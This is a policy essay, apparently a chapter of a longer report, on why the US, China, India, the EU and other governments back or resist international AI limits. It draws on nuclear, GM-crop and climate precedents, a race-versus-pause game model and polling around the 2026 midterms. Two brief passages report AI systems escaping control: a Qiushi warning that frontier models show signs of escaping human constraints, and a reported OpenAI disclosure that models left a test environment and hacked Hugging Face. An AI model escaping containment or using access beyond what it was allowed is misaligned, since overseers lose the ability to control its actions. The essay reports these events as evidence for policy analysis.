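In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) described American policy as a strategy for winning the AI race. He said the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026. More than three-quarters of the billion people who use the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. Global rules could slow these companies and make it harder for them to sell in foreign markets.

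Rivalry with China is a good reason to refuse a limit that binds only American companies, but a weaker reason to refuse one that binds both countries, unless Americans expect China to cheat.

The Trump administration is more willing to talk to China than to work through the UN. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The White House said a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

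American diplomats also object to UN authority on subjects that have little to do with AI. In the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a 2025 resolution about military AI, they said that deciding AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation, though they were willing to discuss the subject elsewhere. In the same document, they complained that a UN report on cybersecurity mentioned gender and the UN's development goals. Given these objections, they might well have opposed a UN role in AI even if no American company led the field.

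Governments can object to the limits themselves as well as to the forum. Just before he met Xi in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and at that point he seemed to oppose limits wherever governments negotiated them. In November, however, he said that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails".

Industry influence is harder to judge because the companies disagree. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September asking developers to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported him, but Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the fears overblown, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026). Eleven days later Amodei and Altman asked the UN Security Council for shared rules. Trump had already called the existential threat from AI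 a "hoax" and criticised Amodei by name.

So the leading developers evidently don't dictate American policy. Nvidia's view is closer to the president's, and the company would presumably sell fewer chips if its customers slowed down, but that doesn't show that Huang persuaded him. Amodei and Altman have interests at stake too, since, as Roytburg points out, a few well-funded companies could most easily meet the testing requirements the two men propose.

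### Why China supports governance without limits

China's position in the race gives it mixed incentives. A cap at today's level would stop American companies from pulling further ahead, but it could also stop Chinese companies from catching up. Global governance without a cap avoids that problem and gives China influence over how it develops.

Some of that influence comes from the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which its members founded by treaty and based in Shanghai (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries (AsiaOne, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*).

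*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026) makes the official case for this kind of governance in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. The essay defends each country's right to choose how it governs AI and opposes imposing a single regulatory model. Under that principle, the Chinese government could join global bodies and still decide for itself what Chinese companies may build.

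The essay also condemns unilateral export controls for splitting the AI supply chain. The principle that every country has an equal right to develop AI also serves China's interests, because if governments accepted it, the United States would find it harder to justify restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Roytburg describes looser chip controls as one of Xi's top requests at the September meeting.

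But China's official worry about AI may be more than a bargaining position. The *Qiushi* essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop goals its makers did not expect and even threaten human survival. A government that only wanted to sell more AI would have little reason to publish this. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan considers it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The post adds that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

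The essay's proposals are much milder than its warning. It recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, because rival powers don't trust each other enough for a full agreement. Cooperating on these subjects might build some trust, but a shared flood-warning system would not restrain a model that escapes human control. The essay also calls for safety red lines that nobody may cross, but it doesn't specify who would draw them.

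### Catching up first

Governments of poorer countries often fear that richer ones will write the rules before everyone else has caught up. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. A rule restricting new capacity now could make that distribution permanent.

India is the clearest example. It argued in Geneva that capacity gaps must close before poorer countries can participate meaningfully. It wants to become a major AI power, so a treaty that took effect today would bind it while it is still catching up.

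These governments want more than computing power. A hospital in Bihar that rents an American model also needs engineers who can adapt it and training data in local languages. The *Qiushi* essay argues that countries without these things also lose out in negotiations, because they can't set the agenda and have to adapt to standards that others wrote. That makes it important to take part in the negotiations, but a delegation without experts may have little to contribute.

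Brazil wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, but it also helped found the Chinese-led organisation and hosted the BRICS summit that put sovereignty and access first. These choices are compatible if Brazil wants both limits on weapons it doesn't expect to rely on and access to civilian technology.

Much poorer countries, such as Malawi, also fear being left behind, and both leading powers offer to help them. China offers membership of its organisation. Kratsios announced that American development agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for American AI, and he promised volunteers with technical skills to help install it. Neither power offers to restrain its own companies, so a poor country is more likely to get something by asking for access than by asking for restraint.

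Kratsios uses the development argument against safety rules, saying that a focus on speculative risks would isolate developing countries from the AI economy. Pakistan, a founding member of China's organisation, made a similar argument at the Security Council. Roytburg reports that it warned against measures that deny countries technology in the name of safety, and reads the warning partly as a criticism of American chip controls. The United States, by contrast, is using the argument to defend its companies.

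The development explanation does not fit every country. Eswatini also has little computing power, but its prime minister asked for rules that authorities could enforce across borders.

### The nuclear precedent

Indian officials have long called the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, discriminatory because it freezes the existing order. The treaty recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which limits the group to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty protects their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and all members promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

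India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and nuclear weapons in 1998. Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, defended the 1998 tests that year in an essay called *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. Other countries responded to the 1974 test by restricting nuclear exports, but in 2008 they exempted India from the main restrictions on civilian trade. An Indian diplomat could conclude that refusing an unequal treaty hurts a country for a few decades but eventually benefits it.

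The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted to prevent superintelligence has some of the same features. Its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would apply only to new training runs, so the United States and China could keep using models larger than any an Indian company would be allowed to train. They would also be the first two members of the council in charge.

The comparison with the Non-Proliferation Treaty is unfair in one respect, because the treaty let five countries keep building better weapons, while the proposed cap would stop American and Chinese companies from training larger models too. AI is also easier to share than warheads, since a developer can copy a model at almost no cost while keeping the original. The leading powers could therefore offer every member access to the models they already have.

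India would have reason to doubt such an offer. More than 50 years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, all five nuclear powers it recognises still have their weapons. A promise to share AI would be more convincing if the developers handed over the models, and enough computing power to run them, before the cap took effect.

Kratsios argues that fear kept the world from fully using nuclear power for decades, and that the same could happen to AI. India's nuclear comparison is about weapons, and much of the disagreement over AI limits is about whether AI is more like nuclear power or nuclear weapons.

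### Would poorer countries gain from limits?

One reply to the development argument is that countries without AI companies have the most to gain from common limits. They would give up little, since no one in Malawi, for example, is close to training a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. They are also exposed to dangers they can't control. If criminals use an American or Chinese model to attack Malawi's power grid, its government can't inspect the model or order the developer to fix it. The *Qiushi* essay describes AI-assisted attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities in 2026, which investigators traced to more than one country.

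This reply is convincing for catastrophic risks, which would affect every country, but less so for a limit that delays useful technology. The government of a country with too few doctors may reasonably accept some extra danger from a better diagnostic model, because people there already die for lack of a diagnosis.

The two sides could still agree on narrower rules. According to Roytburg, Amodei suggested to the Security Council that governments begin with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Such a ban would not take AI tutors or diagnostic tools away from poor countries. Amodei's next step, a system for governments to verify each other's commitments, would be harder to accept, because countries with few experts would depend on other countries' inspectors.

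### Europe's regulatory tradition

The European Union has a different reason to want international rules, because it already has its own. Companies that sell in the EU often follow its rules elsewhere too, since one version of a product is cheaper to maintain than two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect. A treaty can spread European rules further, including to countries where companies would otherwise ignore them.

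The EU plans to meet its obligations under the Council of Europe's AI convention through its existing AI Act, so ratifying the convention changed little for European companies. But if other countries had to adopt similar protections, European companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for following them.

The EU's warning in Geneva about a race to the bottom is consistent with both principle and self-interest. People who believe AI threatens human rights will want other countries to protect those rights, and manufacturers that pay for safety checks will want their foreign competitors to pay for them too.

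But the EU loosened its rules in 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that a package of amendments delayed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, by 16 months, although the Act's transparency rules took effect in August. The delay is not what one would expect from a settled tradition of regulation, and worry about the burden on European businesses explains it better.

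Only weeks later, the European Commission joined the call for mandatory testing of frontier AI. The two decisions are less contradictory than they look, because obligations for high-risk systems affect the many European companies that build or use them, while tests of frontier models would mainly affect American and Chinese developers. France's Mistral AI is the most obvious European company that might also have to comply. The EU's behaviour in 2026 therefore fits its economic interests at least as well as it fits its regulatory tradition.

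The tradition also can't explain why other governments with rules at home don't try to export them. China has binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots, but rejects the idea that all countries should follow one model. Britain and Japan, by contrast, signed the convention without a broad law like the AI Act.

### Could self-interest lead to a moratorium?

Most of these explanations assume that a country ahead in AI benefits from refusing limits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead lead rival powers to pause developing superintelligence, if they were afraid enough of losing control of it.

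They use game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In their model, two countries each decide whether to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the loser gets nothing. A country that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the technology. Both countries then suffer a harm C, measured on the same scale, so a C of 2 means the catastrophe is twice as bad as winning safely is good.

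Suppose the rivals are equally capable and the winner takes everything. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning, for an expected payoff of 0.5. With the model's lower setting for uncertainty, a country that races while the other pauses raises its chance of winning to about 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C). That is about 0.57 if C is 1, which makes racing better, but about 0.45 if C is 2, which makes pausing better.

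A country whose rival is already racing needs a much stronger reason to pause, because its chance of winning drops to 18% and it may suffer the catastrophe anyway. The formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these thresholds for equal rivals:

| Conditions | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
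| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both countries race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between those values, each will do what it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust, because both countries would prefer a joint pause but neither wants to be the only one pausing. Inspections and reliable communication could then be enough to get both to pause.

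Unequal rivals behave differently. A country that would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice has little need to take risks. With the settings in the first row, it pauses whatever its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The trailing country keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of overtaking the leader.

Neither the United States nor China has offered to pause, and the American government is more openly opposed to limits. Yet the model implies that the United States should be more willing to pause, because it has about five times China's share of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. The model can explain the two governments' positions only if American leaders see much less danger than Chinese leaders do. Trump's public statements fit that, though a politician may believe a risk is greater than he says.

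However, the model can't properly represent someone with Trump's stated views. Its formulas tie the speed gained by racing to the risk taken, so a country that sees almost no danger in racing also gains almost no speed from it. Trump seems to think American companies can go fast without serious danger. If racing kept its full advantage but carried only a 1% risk, the first threshold in the table would rise from 1.6 to about 38. The result depends heavily on whether governments believe the 15% figure, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers.

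In the model, pausing also removes all risk. When both countries pause, one of them still develops superintelligence, and does so safely. A real pause might end with nobody knowing how to control the technology. The alternative to racing would then be to go without superintelligence, perhaps for decades, and an ambitious government would see less benefit in pausing.

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several other simplifications in their model. The two countries decide only once, although real governments could change course as they learn more. Other countries might join the race, which would probably make a pause harder. Each country also acts as a single person, whereas a real president may care more about an election in four years than about a distant catastrophe. Self-interest would also not be enough to bring about a pause if neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

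The paper's evidence that governments see increasing danger comes mostly from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the Bletchley summit. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and his administration has since opposed even an advisory panel. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. This affiliation is a reason to check which events the authors chose as evidence, though not to dismiss the mathematics.

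Perceived risk has probably risen among AI companies, in Beijing and in much of Europe. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the warnings from Amodei and *Qiushi* followed within months. But Trump gave no details of the guardrails he announced in November. According to jacquesthibs, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions, but this agreement would not slow the development of civilian models.

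### Which explanation fits the most governments?

A rough count can compare the explanations. For civilian AI, the count covers ten governments. Nine are from the 11 placed on the four-step scale earlier, which also included Eswatini and Bahrain, but the main surveys have no figures for those two. The tenth is Brazil, which belongs between voluntary rules and sharing. The European Union, Japan, Norway and the United Kingdom are at or above voluntary rules, and Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and the United States are below them. For weapons, the count covers the 13 governments compared with their publics' mood earlier.

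Each explanation becomes a simple prediction:

- **Stakes:** the two leading AI powers resist limits on civilian AI, and the 15 biggest military spenders of 2024, as listed by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, resist limits on weapons.
- **Regulatory tradition:** governments with broad, binding AI rules at home support international limits. These are China, South Korea, EU members and Norway, which adopts much of EU law.
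- **Public mood:** governments with hopeful publics resist limits.
- **Development:** governments of poorer countries resist limits.

The table shows how many positions each prediction gets right.

| Explanation | Civilian AI (of 10) | Weapons (of 13) | Total (of 23) | Fits best | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | 6 | 13 | 19 | United States | Indonesia |
| Regulatory tradition | 7 | 9 | 16 | European Union | China |
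| Public mood | 9 | 6 | 15 | Austria | United States |
| Development | 9 | 4 | 13 | India | Eswatini |

In this group, a country's military stakes best explain its position on a treaty. All eight opponents are among the 15 biggest military spenders, and none of the five supporters is. This perfect split overstates the link, since the group includes only five of the treaty's 127 supporters. Estonia, which is not in the group, opposes a treaty but spends far less, and Italy is among the 15 but is not on the list of opponents.

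Regulatory tradition is the hardest explanation to code, and its score for weapons may be partly luck because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover military systems. Public mood scores almost as high. Using the Pew Research Center's figures where they exist would lower public mood's score for civilian AI to seven and raise its score for weapons to nine, for a total of 16.

For civilian AI, public mood and level of development predict the same position for each of the ten governments, and the prediction is wrong only for the United States. So these ten cases can't show whether Indonesia's government puts access first because its people are hopeful or because the country needs computing power. The weapons cases are evidence against both explanations, but stronger evidence against development. Brazil and Mexico want a treaty, while seven rich countries oppose one.

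Combining stakes with development would explain all ten positions on civilian AI. The leading powers don't want to be slowed down, the countries trying to catch up want access first, and the remaining rich countries have less to lose from rules. But a good fit is easier to get when there are two explanations to choose from for each government, and nobody has tested this combination on governments other than those it was based on.

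None of the four explains the change in American policy. The United States was rich, ahead in AI and had a worried public both when it signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024 and when it rejected global governance a year later. CSIS notes that the American statement to the Security Council in 2025 broke with positions from both Trump's first term and Biden's, while most other countries repeated what they had said before. In 2019, under Trump, the United States had endorsed non-binding AI principles from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles placed very little burden on American companies, and the AI industry was far smaller then.

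## Can a worried public push its government towards international limits?

A government with strong reasons to refuse international limits on AI might still accept them if it risked losing votes by refusing. American voters could have applied that pressure in the November 2026 midterm elections, when Democrats won control of Congress. AI was prominent in the campaign, but the debate was almost entirely about domestic rules.

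### How much AI mattered to American voters

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI is moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. The highest figure came from a question about slowing down until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, which makes a slowdown sound temporary and sensible. The lowest came from a question that gave no reason for a slowdown.

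It is harder to say how many people voted on the issue. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that a pollster at the Republican firm Cygnal found AI came last among the reasons people gave, at 1%. Both can be true because a voter can have several major reasons but only one main one, so AI seems to have mattered to many voters but been decisive for very few.

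The clearest results came from local ballot measures on data centres, where the side opposing development won 40 of 41. These voters may have been thinking about electricity bills, noise or the loss of farmland, so the results are weak evidence of their views on superintelligence, and even weaker evidence of their views on treaties.

### What the campaign money bought

Gage reports that super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections, spent $72.3 million on AI campaigns, with $44.4 million coming from groups that favour stronger rules and $27.9 million from groups that favour lighter ones. The largest network on the industry side, Leading the Future, wants a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while the Public First network wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Both networks have backers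 in the AI industry. OpenAI's president is among the biggest donors to Leading the Future, and Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm.

Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Two groups hostile to the industry's money, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. These results are weak evidence that voters punish politicians who are friendly to AI companies, because nine of these ten candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

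Public First's results are a better test because it supported candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Party evidently mattered more than AI policy. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost had records favourable to AI, but this may also reflect party, since Republicans in Congress generally lean towards building data centres.

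The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

Politicians may respond to the election even if AI decided few races, because they only need to suspect that it could lose them their own seats. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's money and strong federal rules to be much more likely.

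### A superintelligence ban with an international clause

The laws Hashim considers likely or possible are all domestic: safety standards, mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, liability for developers, and pauses on building data centres. The main exception to this domestic focus is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

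*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This is a lower bar than in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which concerns AI substantially smarter than humans at everything. The bill would permanently ban such systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

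The last provision would make it American policy to seek international agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Adopting this policy would move the United States from the bottom of the four-step scale to the top. But the bill had not become law by early December, and it would not by itself bind any other country.

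Congress also has limited power over treaties. The president decides whether to negotiate one, and voters can't replace the president in a midterm. Two-thirds of the Senate must then approve the treaty. Midterm voters can replace senators who might block it, but the morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 of the 100 seats, in which case they would still need 11 Republicans.

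Their next chance to do that is in 2028. Vice President JD Vance, a likely Republican candidate, thinks excessive regulation could give China the advantage, according to Stokel-Walker in *Where the candidates stand on AI* (2026). The Democrats may not offer a clear alternative. Irwin, Hashim and Ford note in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the party won with little consensus on the subject. In a September poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026).

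### Would Americans risk falling behind China?

Competition with China is President Trump's main argument against slowing down, but the public finds it less persuasive than he does. In the same September poll, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said that about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

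Polls that make people choose between limiting AI and staying ahead give mixed results. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found that a majority of registered voters preferred stricter regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were split on whether to slow down and potentially fall behind. Some of them probably doubt that an American slowdown would reduce the danger if China carried on.

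Many Americans also don't think the United States has a lead in AI to lose. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 36% think China is more advanced in AI and 12% think the United States is. Republicans care more about American leadership, with 54% calling it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats.

Distrust of China is another obstacle to a treaty. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with limits on AI development. A voter who fears AI but shares this distrust has little reason to demand a treaty unless someone can show her how inspectors would catch cheating.

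### How Chinese leaders learn what people think

Chinese leaders don't face competitive national elections, but officials track public opinion by monitoring social media, running complaint hotlines and publishing draft regulations for comment. Public opinion has already influenced Chinese rules on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how delivery apps kept shortening the time allowed for each order, so riders sped and ran red lights to avoid penalties. The article caused an outcry, and in 2021 regulators told the platforms to relax their deadlines. Rules in force since March 2022 require companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest.

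Officials respond to the public partly because they fear unrest. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) sent requests for help to 2,103 Chinese county governments. About a third responded helpfully to an ordinary request. Counties were considerably more responsive when the writer mentioned organising with others or complaining to higher officials.

People in China have some influence over grievances that officials can fix locally, but much less over foreign policy. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* that censors often left harsh criticism online but removed posts that might bring people together to act. A Chinese movement for an AI treaty would need to bring people together in this way, so it could probably grow only with official approval.

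The Chinese public also shows little sign of asking for limits. It is hopeful about AI and slightly prefers national rules. The recent warning in *Qiushi* that AI could escape human control therefore more likely reflects concern among officials and experts than public pressure.

### Genetically modified crops

Europe's resistance to genetically modified (GM) crops is a better example of public worry influencing a treaty. The first large shipments of GM soybeans arrived in Europe in 1996. Earlier that year, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably infected people, after years of saying beef was safe. Europeans had little reason to trust officials who said GM food was safe too. Supermarkets began removing GM ingredients, and the European Union approved no new GM crops from late 1998 until 2004. In a 2001 Eurobarometer survey, 71% of Europeans said they did not want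 GM food.

The EU then supported strict rules in negotiations on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governments adopted in January 2000. Under the protocol, an exporter must get a country's consent before the first shipment of GM seeds for planting there. The importing country can refuse even if the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain.

European governments also had a legal reason to want a treaty that recognised precaution. In 1998 the EU had lost a case at the World Trade Organization over its ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones, and it could expect a similar challenge over GM crops. Such a treaty would help it defend restrictions it already had. Public worry seems to have affected the treaty by producing restrictions at home, which gave governments a reason to seek support for them abroad.

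The opponents were the Miami Group: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States. Argentina, Canada and the United States grew about 99% of the world's GM crops in 1999. The group blocked an agreement in February 1999 and later won much looser rules for grain and beans meant for eating or processing, which made up most of the trade.

Public opinion doesn't explain the American position on GM food. In a June 2001 poll for ABC News, 52% of Americans thought GM food was unsafe and 93% wanted mandatory labels. But few people voted on the issue, while farmers and seed companies had a lot of money at stake.

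Most developing countries supported strict rules, although their publics were not especially worried. In 2000, an Environics survey of about 35,000 people in 34 countries found that people in poorer countries were generally more likely than Europeans to think the benefits of GM crops outweighed the risks. Their governments were cautious because many had few laboratories or officials to test imported seeds, and some worried about losing European customers for their crops.

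On AI, many of these governments put access before restrictions. The Cartagena Protocol gave weaker governments more control by letting each country refuse a foreign product. They may see an AI treaty as taking control away, because a cap on AI could stop a country from developing its own.

### Climate change

Worry about climate change is widespread in developing countries, but their governments have long resisted binding limits on emissions. *Global Concern about Climate Change, Broad Support for Limiting Emissions* (Stokes, Wike and Carle, 2015) reports a Pew survey of 45,435 people in 40 countries, taken a few months before the Paris climate summit. The median share who called climate change a very serious problem was 74% in Latin America, 61% in Africa and 54% in Europe. The share was 76% in India, 45% in the United States and 18% in China.

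Indians were more worried than Europeans about climate change, but their government was not more eager for binding targets. India and other developing countries had insisted since the 1990s that rich countries should act first because they had caused most of the problem. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol gave binding targets only to industrialised countries. India's emissions per person were about a tenth of America's in 2015, and its government feared that a cap would hold back growth while hundreds of millions of people were still poor.

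The Indian government wasn't necessarily ignoring its public, because people can worry about the climate and still think other countries should do more to protect it. Across the 40 countries, a median of 54% said rich countries should do more than developing ones.

Worry was also a poor predictor of support for an agreement. Few Chinese people saw climate change as very serious, a much smaller share than in the United States. Yet 71% of Chinese people wanted their country to limit emissions as part of a deal in Paris, compared with 69% of Americans.

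American support had little effect because climate ranked low among voters' priorities. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Barack Obama therefore needed a Paris agreement that he could join without Senate approval. In the final hours of the summit, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" in a clause on rich countries' targets, so that the clause would not create a new legal obligation. President Trump later left the agreement, President Biden rejoined it, and Trump left again.

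Voters can sometimes push their government towards international limits, as they did in Australia over the Kyoto Protocol. John Howard's government had refused to ratify the treaty. By 2006, 68% of Australians told the Lowy Institute, a think tank, that global warming was a serious problem that required action now, even at significant cost. The opposition leader, Kevin Rudd, promised to ratify the protocol, won the 2007 election and ratified it on the day he took office.

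The treaty was easier to ratify because it posed little threat to Australia's coal industry. Australia's target allowed its emissions to rise to 8% above their 1990 level. When a later government introduced a carbon price, which businesses and households could notice, the next one repealed it.

### What it takes, and who has it

Australia's experience suggests that public worry changes a treaty position only when the issue matters at elections, the public connects its worry to an international agreement, and no strong economic interest stands in the way. All three conditions held for Rudd. For Americans who wanted GM labels in 2001, the issue did not matter at elections and a strong economic interest stood in the way. Indians who worried about the climate also faced an economic obstacle, which many of them probably recognised.

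The table applies these conditions to AI. The figures for worry show the share of people in Pew's 2025 survey who were mainly concerned about AI. The column on international rules uses Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which didn't ask about treaties.

| Country | Worried public? | Does AI matter at elections? | Does the public prefer international rules? | Are economic interests compatible with limits? |
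|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes (50%) | Somewhat, mainly through data centres | No clear preference | No, it has the leading developers |
| China | Probably not | No competitive national elections | No, slightly prefers national rules | No, it wants to catch up |
| India | No (19%) | Unclear | Yes | No, it wants to catch up |
| Brazil | Yes (48%) | Unclear | Yes | Partly, but it wants access |
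| United Kingdom | Yes (39%) | Unclear | Yes | Partly |
| Germany | Somewhat (29%) | Unclear | Yes | Mostly |

No country clearly meets all three conditions. Brazil and the United Kingdom come closest, but their publics only mildly prefer international rules, and there is little evidence that voters in either country would vote a government out over AI.

Public pressure would matter most in the United States, but it is far from producing a treaty there. A presidential candidate could change that by promising to negotiate limits with China, as Rudd promised to ratify Kyoto. This promise would be much harder to keep than Rudd's, because the limits would restrict some of the country's most valuable companies.

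Domestic rules could be a more likely route to international limits, as they were for GM crops in Europe. If Congress required American developers to pass safety tests before releasing new models, they would face costs and delays that Chinese rivals might avoid. Some developers would try to get the law repealed, but others might ask their government to negotiate the same requirement for developers in other countries.
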